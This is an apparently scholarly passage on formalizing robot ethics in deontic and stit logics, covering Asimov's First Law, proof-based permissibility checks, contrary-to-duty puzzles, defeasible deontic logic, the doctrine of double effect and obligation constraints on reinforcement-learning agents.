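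The formula resembles a prohibition. In SDL, *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* is true, and ⊙ₓ¬*p* has the same shape. But ⊙ₓ¬*p* requires every optimal choice of the robot to guarantee that *p* does not occur, and it contains no condition about where *p* comes from. If *p* is "Ann has a broken leg", the robot must rule out falls, falling shelves and other robots. Forbidding an agent a *state* amounts to a duty to prevent it. To forbid the agent's *act*, one has to put the negation in front of the agency operator:

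- Duty to prevent: Injurious(*p*, y) → ⊙ₓ¬*p*
- Prohibition: Injurious(*p*, y) → ⊙ₓ¬[x]*p*

The second formula requires only that the robot not see to it that *p*. It follows from the first, because a choice that guarantees not-*p* cannot also guarantee *p*, but it does not imply the first.

The prohibition is still a poor translation of "may not injure", because "see to it" means "guarantee". A third version uses a predicate for the act of injuring, ⊙ₓ¬Injures(x, y), so it needs a definition of when a robot injures someone. The table applies all three versions to the warehouse, assuming for the third that failing to help does not count as injuring.

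| Situation | Duty to prevent | Prohibition on seeing to it | Prohibition on injuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging an arm would certainly hit Ann | Must not swing | Must not swing | Must not swing |
| Ann may step into the aisle | Must wait | May drive | Must wait |
| A shelf is falling on Ann and only the robot can stop it | Must stop it | Must stop it | May stand by |
| A shelf is falling on Ann and Bob could also stop it | Must stop it | May stand by | May stand by |

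The middle column is wrong about the aisle, because it permits any risk that might end without harm. In the first shelf case, it forbids the robot to stand still, which is unexpected for a rule against inflicting harm. If standing still leaves open only histories in which the shelf hits Ann, then the robot guarantees her injury by doing so, and stit logic does not distinguish this from pushing the shelf over. Unlike Weld and Etzioni's agent, a robot under this prohibition cannot always comply by doing nothing. Once Bob can step in, the robot's inaction no longer guarantees Ann's injury, so the robot has no duty to act, even if Bob then does nothing.

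### Injuries beyond the robot's reach

Philosophers have long debated the principle that "ought" implies "can", which frees agents from duties they cannot fulfil. Van Berkel and Lyon (2021), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalize ten versions of it and identify the one built into Horty's logic: ⊙ₓ*p* → ◇[x]*p*. If x ought to see to it that *p*, then x has a choice that guarantees *p*. This holds because every optimal choice then guarantees *p*, and with finitely many choices, at least one is optimal.

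Combined with the First Law formula, this gives

Injurious(*p*, y) → ◇[x]¬*p*.

Every robot can guarantee that no injurious state occurs. It follows that if some robot cannot prevent a state, that state is not injurious. For example, a landslide that buried people on another continent would not count as injuring them if a warehouse robot could not have prevented it.

If the model also records that being buried is injurious and that the robot cannot prevent it, the model contradicts the law. Classical logic derives every formula from a contradiction, so a robot that acts only when it can prove that an action is permitted could prove this of every action. The contradiction arises even if Ann only came to work with a broken leg, because the injury is settled and no choice the robot makes can guarantee its absence. A dont-disturb constraint avoids the contradiction by protecting only conditions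 that hold at the start.

The independence of agents makes the problem worse. Suppose Ann has a hammer and can make sure that she breaks her own finger. Independence means she can make that choice whatever the robot does at that moment, so the robot cannot guarantee that her finger stays whole. The same argument applies to two robots. If one can break Ann's finger for certain, the other cannot guarantee that the first will not do so, yet the formula requires that guarantee. The formula is therefore consistent only if nobody except the robot under obligation can inflict an injury for certain. When two robots are both under the obligation, this means that neither can.

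An obvious repair is to restrict the duty to injuries that the robot can rule out:

(Injurious(*p*, y) ∧ ◇[x]¬*p*) → ⊙ₓ¬*p*.

This removes the absurd conclusion about landslides, but it also removes reasonable duties. If the robot shouts a warning, Ann will probably put the hammer down, but she remains free to ignore it. The repaired law does not require the robot to shout, because shouting does not guarantee that she will put the hammer down. A robot that could cut the risk of an injury from 90 per cent to 1 per cent would have no duty to do so under this law, because some risk would remain.

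Preventing some injuries takes several steps. A robot may have to accept responsibility for a patient now and respond to an alarm later. Because accepting does not guarantee a response, the robot has no duty to accept when that choice is evaluated alone. For such cases, Horty evaluates strategies, which fix a choice at each moment in a series. In his example, as Pigozzi and van der Torre report it, Professor Procrastinate can accept a book review and write it (worth 10), accept and never write it (0), or decline (5). Accepting and then writing is the best strategy, so he ought to accept. If only his first choice is evaluated, he has no such duty, because accepting may lead to 10 or to 0, while declining yields 5.

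Another response is to change what "can" means. Two alternatives from van Berkel and Lyon's list show how much depends on it.

| Reading of "can" | Condition on a duty to prevent *p* | Result in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Actual possibility | ◇¬*p* | The robot may have a duty to keep Ann from using the hammer, though only Ann can make sure that she doesn't |
| Ability (Horty's logic) | ◇[x]¬*p* | The robot may have a duty not to hit Ann in the aisle, since waiting guarantees this |
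| Control | ◇[x]¬*p* ∧ ◇[x]*p* | The robot has no duty about the aisle, since it cannot guarantee that it *will* hit her |

Requiring only actual possibility allows duties that the robot has no sure way to fulfil. Requiring control, which van Berkel and Lyon call perhaps too strong, would excuse the robot from avoiding any accident that also depends on the victim. For a harm-avoidance rule, the ability reading is the least bad of the three, if we accept that the rule does not cover every injury.

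Agents can sometimes prevent together what none of them can prevent alone. In Horty's example, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and collide if both swerve or if neither does. Neither driver can guarantee that there will be no collision, so neither has a duty to guarantee it. If the dominance definition is applied to the pair as a single agent, as the Bochum notes do for groups, the pair ought to avoid the collision, but the definition doesn't determine which driver should swerve. Lyon and van Berkel's example of two cyclists on a two-lane road adds a traffic law that obliges each cyclist to keep left. Each can guarantee this, and if both comply, they do not collide. A rule about acts within each agent's power therefore secures an outcome that a rule about injuries could not oblige either agent to guarantee.

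The weaker prohibition also needs a correction to fit the principle. As defined above, [x]*p* is true of anything already settled, so the robot would count as seeing to it that Ann has the broken leg she arrived with. Van Berkel and Lyon describe a "deliberative" operator that adds the condition ◇¬*p*, which excludes such cases. With that operator, a robot can always comply with the prohibition for any single injury. If the injury is not settled, some history avoids it, and the choice that contains this history does not guarantee the injury. But the robot may be unable to comply with two such prohibitions together. If a runaway forklift will certainly hit Ann when the robot steers left and Bob when it steers right, the robot can obey either prohibition but not both.

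## Permitted only if proved permissible: the proof-based method for robots

Murakami's axioms let a program derive obligations by manipulating formulas, and Bringsjord and colleagues proposed controlling robots with such derivations. They want a proof that each meaningful action a robot takes is at least permissible under its ethical code, the set of rules humans have chosen for it. They also want the robot to perform every action the code makes obligatory, as far as ties and conflicts allow.

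### From an ethical code to a proof

People choose the code, and the method does not prescribe its content. Overseers could even mix ethical theories, for example a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and strict duties for mercy killing. Someone then translates the code from English into a deontic logic and adds two sets of formulas that contain no ethics. One set states general truths, such as that if a is later than b and b is later than c, then a is later than c. The other describes features of the workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. The theorem prover uses the translated code and both sets of formulas.

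To show that robot x may do *p*, the prover must derive ¬⊙ₓ¬*p*, which means x has no obligation to avoid *p*. A code that lists only duties seldom yields such proofs. If the code's only rule is to deliver medication on time, the robot can prove that it may deliver medication, because obligations never conflict in Horty's logic. It cannot prove that it may open the blinds. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore expect a real code to classify every basic action as permissible, obligatory or forbidden.

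If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behavior and human overseers decide, using a program that lets them query theorem provers and add their own reasoning. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer natural deduction to resolution, which many provers use, because the overseers have to be able to read the proofs. Few people can follow resolution proofs, whereas a natural deduction proof proceeds from suppositions to their consequences, much as people reason.

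### Two robots in intensive care

Their example takes place in a hospital in 2020, then 14 years in the future. Robot 1 cares for a patient who is on life support but should gradually recover. Robot 2 cares for a patient in fair condition whose extreme pain requires a very costly drug. Each robot has one harmful action available:

- *term*: robot 1 ends its patient's life support without authorization, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die.
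- *delay*: robot 2 delays its patient's pain medication to save the hospital money.

The operator ⊙₁ stands for what robot 1 ought to see to, and [1] for what it does see to, with ⊙₂ and [2] used the same way for robot 2. There are four candidate codes.

| Code | Formula | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → ⊙₁*term* | Robot 1 ends life support |
| O | O → ⊙₂¬*delay* | Robot 2 gives the medication on time |
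| J∗ | J∗ → (J ∧ ⊙₂*delay*) | Robot 1 ends life support and robot 2 delays the medication |
| O∗ | O∗ → (O ∧ ⊙₁¬*term*) | Robot 1 continues life support and robot 2 gives the medication on time |

Four more formulas label the possible outcomes. The best outcome, for instance, has the formula ([1]¬*term* ∧ [2]¬*delay*) → (+!!).

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Continues life support | Gives the medication | +!! (best) |
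| Continues life support | Delays it | − |
| Ends life support | Gives the medication | −! |
| Ends life support | Delays it | −!! (worst) |

A code specifies what the robots ought to do, while the outcome formulas concern what they actually do. Bringsjord and colleagues connect the two by assuming ⊙ₓ⊙ₓ*p* → [x]*p*, which means that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that *p*, then it does see to it that *p*. They call such doubled obligations "stringent" and describe them as more demanding than ordinary ones.

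In Horty's logic, however, every obligation is stringent. Whether a robot has an obligation at a given moment depends on its optimal choices at that moment, not on which history then occurs. A robot that has an obligation on one history therefore has it on all of them, so every choice guarantees the obligation. Thus ⊙ₓ*p* implies ⊙ₓ⊙ₓ*p*, and the assumption means that the robots fulfil all their obligations.

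The overseers then ask, for each code, whether the prover can derive (+!!) from it. For O∗ it can:

1. Suppose O∗ is in force. Then O holds, and so does ⊙₁¬*term*.
2. O gives ⊙₂¬*delay*.
3. Because the robots fulfil their obligations, [1]¬*term* and [2]¬*delay*.
4. The formula for the best outcome gives (+!!).

The other three queries fail. Under O, robot 1 has no duty, so it may end life support. J requires robot 1 to end it, and J∗ leads to the worst outcome. The answer is "no" both for a code that allows the best outcome and for one that guarantees the worst, so the overseers would have to ask which codes imply (−!!) to identify J∗.

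### What people put in by hand

The proof shows that if O∗ is in force, the robots fulfil their obligations and the outcome formulas are correct, then the outcome has the label "+!!". Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (2007) summarizes the example and lists both the comments on outcomes and the assumption about obligations among the things people coded.

Only the labels contain information about harm. The prover treats *term* as a bare symbol, and no formula encodes the fact that ending life support kills anyone. If someone swapped the best and worst labels, the prover would select J∗ by an equally valid proof. Whoever wrote the labels had already decided that neither patient should suffer, which is also what O∗ requires, so we learn little from the query in this small example. We could learn more by querying a code with hundreds of interacting rules, whose consequences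 nobody could work out by reading it.

The assumption that robots fulfil their obligations is stronger as an axiom than as a statement about the actual course of events. The statement means only that the robots behaved well, whereas an axiom added to the logic holds on every history. Robot 1's obligation not to end life support also holds on every history, so robot 1 continues life support on every history. It then no longer has the option of ending life support, and the logic cannot represent a robot that violates a duty.

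The four queries evaluate codes, so they do not test the rule that a robot must prove an action permissible before performing it. Applying that rule to the example shows a problem with suspending the robot. Under code O, robot 1 can prove neither that it may end life support nor that it may continue it. Suspending it is harmless as long as the machine keeps running. Under code J, robot 2 has the same problem with the medication, but its patient gets no pain relief while it waits for the overseers, so suspension has the same effect as *delay*.

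### The same example in description logic

The SDL version by Furbach and colleagues doesn't require assuming that robots fulfil their obligations, but it proves something weaker. They translate SDL into a description logic, a language for classes of things and relations between them, so that they can use existing provers. Each possible world becomes an individual, and a relation r links it to its ideal alternatives. "It ought to be that *p*" becomes ∀r.*p*, which means that everything r links to has the property *p*. The rule against conflicting obligations becomes the statement that r links every world to at least one ideal alternative.

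To test O∗, Furbach and colleagues add the claims that O∗ holds and that some ideal world lacks the label (+!!), then use a prover called Hyper to search for a contradiction. Hyper finds one for O∗, so every ideal world under O∗ has the best outcome, but it finds none for the other codes. The best outcome therefore ought to occur under O∗. Furbach and colleagues write that it "will come to pass", but their formulas are consistent with an actual world in which robot 1 ends life support anyway. Bringsjord and colleagues need the extra assumption because they conclude that the best outcome does occur.

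Hyper took 0.048 seconds for the proof, or about 2.6 seconds including translation. The example is too small for these times to indicate much about how long a real hospital's code would take.

The same program can check whether a code is consistent, and overseers should run this check first. A code that combined J∗ and O∗ would oblige robot 2 both to delay the medication and not to delay it. From that contradiction the prover could also derive (+!!), so the code would pass the test for the best outcome.

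### Proof and testing

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that proof gives better grounds for trust than testing, because a robot that has passed every test can still fail the next time, while a valid proof from true premises guarantees its conclusion. They add that ethicists already reason in explicit sentences and that logic has served computer science well. They do not claim that theirs is the only approach that could succeed.

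The argument is right about inference but leaves open how anyone knows that the premises are true. Someone has to check whether the floor plan is current and whether the "continue life support" command keeps the machine running. The assumption that robots fulfil their obligations covers motors, sensors and software, and engineers would have to support it largely with evidence that is unreliable by the argument's standard. Some premises may come from other machines. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, ask how an agent should adjudicate between other agents' reports when it must use them to solve an ethical problem. Proof still has an advantage over testing because it covers every case the premises allow, including cases that nobody thought to test.

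The ethical code is also a premise, and implementing it faithfully can expose a mistake in it. The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalized several versions of it in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a more expressive logic. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe the house that would not evacuate, which resulted from a different formalization of the doctrine.

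In their example, a smart home is on fire at night. The system can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can leave only if they can see. Turning on the lights counts as −1 because it uses resources, and getting people to safety counts as +10, so doing both is worth 9. But the doctrine forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People would not have escaped without the lights, so the program treats the lights as a bad means to a good end and rules out the evacuation.

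The program applied the formal doctrine correctly. Its designers had not foreseen the result, and Dennis and Fisher doubt that stakeholders who approved each line of the model would have noticed it either. The developers at first could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards keeping the doctrine and changing the description of the house, so that the use of resources is a separate effect of having the lights on. The lights would then be neutral, and the bad effect would no longer be a means to the escape.

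### A governor that ranks tasks

Dennis and Fisher propose verifying two kinds of property: that the program correctly carries out its ethical theory, and that the theory gives the right answer in particular scenarios. An example of the second kind is "always evacuate in a fire, whatever the time of day".

They illustrate the former with a robot that shares a space with a person and some dangerous locations. When the person seems about to walk into danger, a planner generates points where the robot could intercept her, and a simulator predicts the result of each task. A separate program, the governor agent, ranks the tasks by Asimov's laws. One task is better than another under the First Law if it keeps the person further from danger.

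To verify the governor, the developers disconnected it from the planner and simulator and supplied every possible set of comparisons between two or three tasks. Under each law, either task in a pair may be better, or the two may be equal, so the three pairs formed by three tasks give 27 combinations per law. A model checker searched the combinations and confirmed, for example, that the governor selects a task that violates the Third Law only if every other task violates the First or Second. The check does not test whether the simulator's predictions are accurate. As Dennis and Fisher point out, it also does not show that these priorities match what the people concerned value.

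A governor that ranks tasks can choose the least bad option at once, whereas a robot that must first prove an action permissible may still be waiting for its overseers when the person reaches the danger. But a ranking alone doesn't show when even the best option is unacceptable.

In one example scenario, an uncrewed aircraft must make an emergency landing. Its code ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. A model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available. The designers still had to decide which landing was right in each case.

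### Obligations derived from reward

High wind can stop a drone from doing what it ought to, but if the wind's effects are known, a program can calculate how likely the drone is to do it. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) combine deontic logic with Markov decision processes. Under their definition, an agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal policy guarantees A. A can be a statement about probability, such as "the chance of never entering the playground is at least 75 per cent".

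This definition replaces Horty's dominance with expected value, so the size and likelihood of an injury now matter. In the warehouse example, the robot had no duty to wait under dominance, even though hitting Ann was valued at minus one million. Under expected value, it must wait if the chance that she steps into the aisle exceeds about 5 in a million.

Their program finds an optimal policy, deletes all the actions that the policy doesn't use and passes the result to a model checker. For a cart that balances a pole, modelled with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, each check with a reported time took between 20 and 25 seconds. If several policies are optimal, the program uses a tie-breaking rule to select one. It may therefore report an obligation that only the selected policy fulfils, although the definition requires every optimal policy to fulfil it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas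 note that the program could instead check every optimal policy.

The definition has a more serious problem when the reward omits something important. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example, a drone carries biohazardous material across a windy city. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point anywhere else, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route, which almost certainly crosses a children's playground. Because this policy does not ensure that the drone avoids the playground with 75 per cent probability, the definition gives the drone no obligation to do so. The researchers want the drone to avoid it, so they impose the obligation as a design requirement and revise the policy to fit. They use the same formula for what the optimal policy already ensures and for what the designers demand.

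Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to reconcile the two uses by treating a demanded obligation as what an agent would do if it maximized a second, unstated reward. But writing down that reward requires knowing which courses of events are best, which is what the obligation was supposed to specify. They acknowledge that this circularity seems to make the second reward unnecessary, contrary to the premise that obligations derive from values. Their main theorem uses only the statement about probability inside the obligation, not the logic of agency.

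### Revising a policy to meet an obligation

The wind blows the drone off course on 30 per cent of its moves, and no policy avoids the playground with a probability above 0.998. A rule requiring certainty would be impossible to satisfy, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set the threshold at 0.75.

The methods revise the policy in small steps along gradients, the directions in which a quantity rises fastest. One method averages the gradient for expected reward with the gradient for avoiding the playground. Another follows the avoidance gradient while the probability of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, and the reward gradient otherwise.

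| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for reward alone | Near 0 | 142 |
| Revised by alternating | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |
| Revised by averaging | Almost 1 | Just under 110 |

The alternating method keeps more of the reward, but its policy still takes the drone over the playground on about one flight in four. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold should come from a risk analysis that reflects how much risk stakeholders will accept. Stakeholders can at least see from the figures what they would give up. In these runs, near-certain avoidance lowered the reward by only about 10 points more than avoidance three times out of four.

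They also tested agents that had to discover the rewards by exploring 24 random grids, while a shield blocked forbidden actions. Agents that learned only from reward never broke the rule while shielded, but without the shield their policies would have satisfied the obligation with an average probability below 0.2. This supports Gordon's objection that blocking an action does not make the rest of the plan sound. When the researchers also revised the policies towards meeting the obligation, the average probability rose and then levelled out below the threshold.

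Makarova and Abbas begin instead with a policy that satisfies the constraint. For each state, their algorithm considers only actions that pass a constraint test and switches to the one that most improves the reward. They prove that it ends with a compliant policy that no single permitted change improves, though a better compliant policy may exist. In one run on a six-state grid, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best compliant policy had a value of 78.71. Adding random exploration helped, but when the robot needed at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

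The test as printed also has a gap that the proof does not cover. Suppose a robot must reach its charger with probability at least 0.9, and its current policy is to go straight there. The algorithm tests the action "wait" by assuming that the robot waits once and then follows the current policy. The robot would still reach the charger, so waiting passes the test. If waiting earns more reward, the algorithm makes it the policy for that state, and the robot then waits every time and never reaches the charger. Makarova and Abbas also checked in their experiments whether each final policy satisfied the constraint, which would catch this error.

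## Conflicting and broken obligations

A code that obliges a robot both to delay a patient's medication and not to delay it contains a drafting error, which overseers can find by checking the code for consistency. Other conflicts come from the situation. Suppose shelves are falling on Ann and Bob at opposite ends of the warehouse. The robot has a reasonable duty to rescue each of them, but it has time to reach only one, whichever it chooses.

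Broken duties raise a different problem from conflicting ones. If a robot ought not to spill oil but does, it then has a duty to clean the floor. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies once the agent has violated another obligation. The two duties do not conflict, since a robot that spills nothing violates neither. A logic can handle one problem well and still fail on the other.

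### Two rescues in standard deontic logic

Let *a* be "the robot rescues Ann" and *b* be "the robot rescues Bob". SDL then derives a contradiction:

1. O*a* and O*b*. These are the two duties.
2. *a* → ¬*b*. The robot cannot rescue both, and the model includes this as an axiom.
3. O(*a* → ¬*b*), from 2 by necessitation.
4. O¬*b*, from O*a* and 3 by K.
5. ¬O¬*b*, from O*b* by D.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Dont-disturb constraints never conflict in this way because an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing, whereas a duty to rescue requires action.

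Dropping D, the axiom that rules out conflicts, allows O*b* and O¬*b* to both be true, but the remaining rules then make every sentence obligatory. For any sentence *q*, the formula ¬*b* → (*b* → *q*) is a tautology, so necessitation gives O(¬*b* → (*b* → *q*)). Applying K with O¬*b* gives O(*b* → *q*), and applying it again with O*b* gives O*q*. The robot therefore ought to rescue Ann and also ought to break her arm. Logicians call this deontic explosion. In terms of possible worlds, conflicting duties leave no world ideal, so every sentence is trivially true in all the ideal worlds.

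If a robot must prove that an action is permissible before taking it, SDL with D allows it to do anything, because it can prove from the contradiction that any action is permissible. If D is dropped, every action is both obligatory and forbidden, so the robot finds no such proof and stands still while both shelves fall.

### The surgeon and the gentle murderer

Roderick Chisholm published the standard puzzle about broken duties in 1963. Bringsjord and colleagues present it using a surgeon, Jones. Let *s* be "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and *t* be "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate".

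| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*s* | Jones ought to operate |
| 2 | O(*s* → *t*) | It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient |
| 3 | ¬*s* → O¬*t* | If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will |
| 4 | ¬*s* | He doesn't operate |
| 5 | O*s* → O*t* | From 2 by K |
| 6 | O*t* | From 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬*t* | From 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬*t* | From 6 by D, contradicting 7 |

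The first four lines describe a perfectly possible situation, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that it has occurred in some hospital.

O covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only the consequent in line 3. Giving both lines the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 2 becomes *s* → O*t*, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. If line 3 becomes O(¬*s* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1, and SDL still derives O*t* but no longer derives O¬*t*. Jones then ought to tell the patient about an operation that will not take place.

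A second puzzle, due to Forrester (1984), needs only one conditional. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses it to introduce contrary-to-duty obligations. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Smith does murder him. Let *m* stand for "Smith murders Jones" and *g* for "Smith murders Jones gently". The premises are O¬*m*, *m* → O*g* and *m*, so O*g* follows. Murdering gently is a way of murdering, so *g* → *m* is a logical truth. Necessitation and K then allow us to derive O*m* from O*g*. Smith therefore ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first premise. The same kind of step led, harmlessly, from a duty to mail a letter to a duty to mail or burn it.

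A robot could face a broken obligation even if it never broke a rule itself, because the people who work with it will sometimes fail in their duties. If Jones fails to operate, a nursing robot on the ward has to decide what to tell the patient. The method of Bringsjord and colleagues does not provide for situations that are already immoral. In 2006 they were still trying to adapt and mechanize logics that could handle them.

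### Obligations with conditions

One reply makes the condition part of the operator. O(*q* | *p*) reads "*q* is obligatory given *p*". The usual interpretation ranks possible worlds from better to worse and counts O(*q* | *p*) as true if *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. For the surgeon, one suitable ranking is:

1. He operates and tells the patient.
2. He operates without telling the patient.
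3. He does neither.
4. He tells the patient but does not operate.

The best world overall contains surgery and disclosure, so both are unconditionally obligatory. In the best world without surgery, he says nothing, so O(¬*t* | ¬*s*) is also true. The two obligations about disclosure don't contradict each other because they have different conditions.

The nursing robot still has to choose which verdict to act on. It should act on the second only once it is settled that Jones will not operate. If he is just late, the condition ¬*s* does not yet hold, and staying silent could deprive the patient of information she needs.

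Forrester's puzzle also no longer produces a contradiction. In the best worlds where Smith murders Jones, he does it gently. He murders Jones in all of those worlds, so the logic derives O(*m* | *m*), but this is trivial. The unconditional prohibition O¬*m* still holds.

This approach handles the two rescues less well. If saving Ann and saving Bob are equally good, the robot saves Ann in some of the best worlds and Bob in others, so it ought to save one or the other but has no duty to save either one in particular. Adding both specific duties as premises brings the contradiction back, so the logic avoids the conflict only by not allowing both duties to hold.

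### Prioritized defaults

After developing the dominance account of obligation, Horty proposed treating duties as defaults with priorities. A default, such as "if Bob is in danger, rescue Bob", has a condition and a conclusion. The agent looks for a set of defaults it can accept together. A default belongs in the set if its condition holds, its conclusion is consistent with the facts and the other accepted conclusions, and no stronger applicable default supports the opposite conclusion.

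In the rescue example, suppose a rule gives priority to the person in greater danger, and that person is Bob. The robot accepts the default for Bob and drops the default for Ann, because it cannot rescue both. It never combines the two conclusions, so the conflict does not imply that everything is obligatory.

The surgeon does not operate, which contradicts the default "operate", so that default drops out. The rule "if he operates, he tells the patient" does not apply. Only "if he doesn't operate, he doesn't tell the patient" remains, which is good advice for the surgeon. But the missed operation no longer counts as a violation, because the theory treats a duty that someone has broken just like a duty that something more important has overridden. Likewise, Smith ought to be gentle, but the prohibition on murder drops out, so his murder does not count as a violation. A robot therefore could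 not use this version of the theory to detect misconduct it had to report.

### Defeasible deontic logic

DDL can still derive an obligation that has been broken because it separates facts from obligations. The fact ¬*s* does not attack the conclusion O*s*, and a violation occurs when both hold.

Neufeld and colleagues describe three kinds of rule. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows when its conditions hold. That of a defeasible rule follows unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defeater only blocks a conclusion, so one can use it to express a permission. A superiority relation, written >, states which of two conflicting rules is stronger. The disk agent's rules could be:

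- *r*₁, a defeasible rule: if paper.tex is a user's document, it is obligatory not to delete it.
- *r*₂, a defeater: if paper.tex is on tape, deletion is permitted.
- *r*₃, a defeasible rule: if the user orders the deletion, it is obligatory to delete it.

When the document is on tape and the user has not ordered the deletion, the defeater blocks the prohibition. When there is no copy and the user orders the deletion, the result depends on the superiority relation. The agent refuses if *r*₁ > *r*₃, as Weld and Etzioni's ranking requires, and obeys if *r*₃ > *r*₁.

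To derive O*p* in DDL, the prover needs a strict or defeasible rule for *p* whose conditions hold. For every rule for ¬*p*, it must also show either that the rule's conditions fail or that a stronger applicable rule for *p* defeats it. The number of steps grows linearly with the size of the theory, so DDL takes much less computation than the stit logics.

The surgeon's duties become three rules: he ought to operate; if he operates, he ought to tell the patient; if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient. Given the fact that he doesn't operate (¬*s*), the prover discards the second rule because its condition fails, and derives O*s* and O¬*t*. Both conclusions are right, and O*s* together with ¬*s* represents the violation. If a drafter instead makes the second rule depend on the *duty* to operate, both rules about disclosure apply, and the prover derives neither O*t* nor O¬*t*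 until someone ranks the two rules.

DDL also avoids Forrester's contradiction, because it derives only what its rules support. It does not infer O*m* from O*g* unless someone adds a rule for that inference. But it also misses useful consequences. If a robot ought to move a pallet to bay 3, it ought to move the pallet, but in DDL someone may have to add a rule to derive the second obligation from the first.

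Some versions of defeasible deontic logic (DDL) have an operator for compensating duties, which Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) write as ⊗ in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. The conclusion *b*₁ ⊗ *b*₂ means that *b*₁ is obligatory and that *b*₂ becomes obligatory if *b*₁ turns out false. For example, one rule requires their simulated robot arm to keep a cube out of a forbidden cell and, if the cube ends up there, to move it out. Waldner and colleagues value DDL partly because an agent can violate an initial obligation and still remain within the law.

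That feature suits some broken duties better than others. Restoring paper.tex from tape may well make up for deleting it. But under the rule "do not murder ⊗ murder gently", a gentle murderer would remain within the law. Two separate rules describe Smith's case more accurately, because he can then fulfil the second while still violating the first.

### The doctrine of double effect

A robot may be able to rescue one person only by harming another. For such cases, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state the doctrine of double effect as five conditions, all of which an action must meet to be permissible:

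1. The action is not itself forbidden.
2. Its net benefit exceeds some positive threshold γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

They formalize the first four. The fifth concerns what the agent would prefer if things were different, and they leave it for later because such reasoning is hard to compute.

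The deontic cognitive event calculus extends the event calculus, a theory of which events make fluents start and stop holding, with operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires and intends. Its obligation operator takes an agent, a time, a situation and an action, so every duty depends on a situation, and its developers report that this blocks the standard contradictions of standard deontic logic. Under one inference rule, if an agent believes that it is in a situation, and correctly believes that it ought to do something there, it intends to do it. A robot with duties to rescue both Ann and Bob would therefore intend both rescues, even though it could carry out only one.

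To test the fourth condition, the program takes a bad effect that holds before a good one and deletes from the model every formula that mentions a person or thing involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the program counts the bad effect as a means to it.

The researchers tried this on two trolley problems that psychologists had used to study moral judgment. A runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move in time. In the first case, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it, which kills him. Each death counts as −1 and γ is 0.5, so each action gains 1 because one person dies instead of two.

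| | Switch the trolley | Push the person |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check the fourth condition | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| If the victim is removed from the model | The two still survive | The two die |
| Verdict | Permitted | Not permitted |

These verdicts match common judgments. Only the fourth condition separates the cases, because the program found that the agent intends no bad effect in either. The agent intends only to save the two people, a duty the researchers supplied as a premise. Without the fourth condition, the program would permit the push.

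The result therefore depends on the definition of "means", which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe as far from perfect. It can forbid rescues in which an injury is only a side effect. Suppose the robot asks Bob to pull Ann clear of a shelf, and he sprains his wrist just before she is safe. Without Bob in the model, Ann is not saved, so the sprain counts as a means to her rescue and the robot is forbidden to ask for his help. The test removes Bob from the model when it should remove only his injury. The formalization that prevented the evacuation of the burning house had a similar fault.

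Applying the doctrine also requires knowing the agent's intentions. The researchers imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs, so it fails the test even though it does the same thing. An overseer cannot apply the doctrine to a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs. The overseer could ask such a system to report its intentions, but would then have to trust the answer. A planner is easier to check because its intentions are written into its goal.

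### A supervisor for a learning agent

Agents trained by reinforcement learning seldom have explicit intentions to inspect. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues proposed checking the agents' actions instead. Their normative supervisor is a separate program that uses DDL to determine which of an agent's available actions comply with a list of rules. The rules are stored outside the agent, so its owners can change them without retraining it.

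They tested it on Pac-Man, an arcade game whose character eats food pellets in a maze where two ghosts wander. A ghost normally kills Pac-Man, but after he eats a "power pellet" he can temporarily eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The main rule forbids him to eat ghosts, which makes him "vegan".

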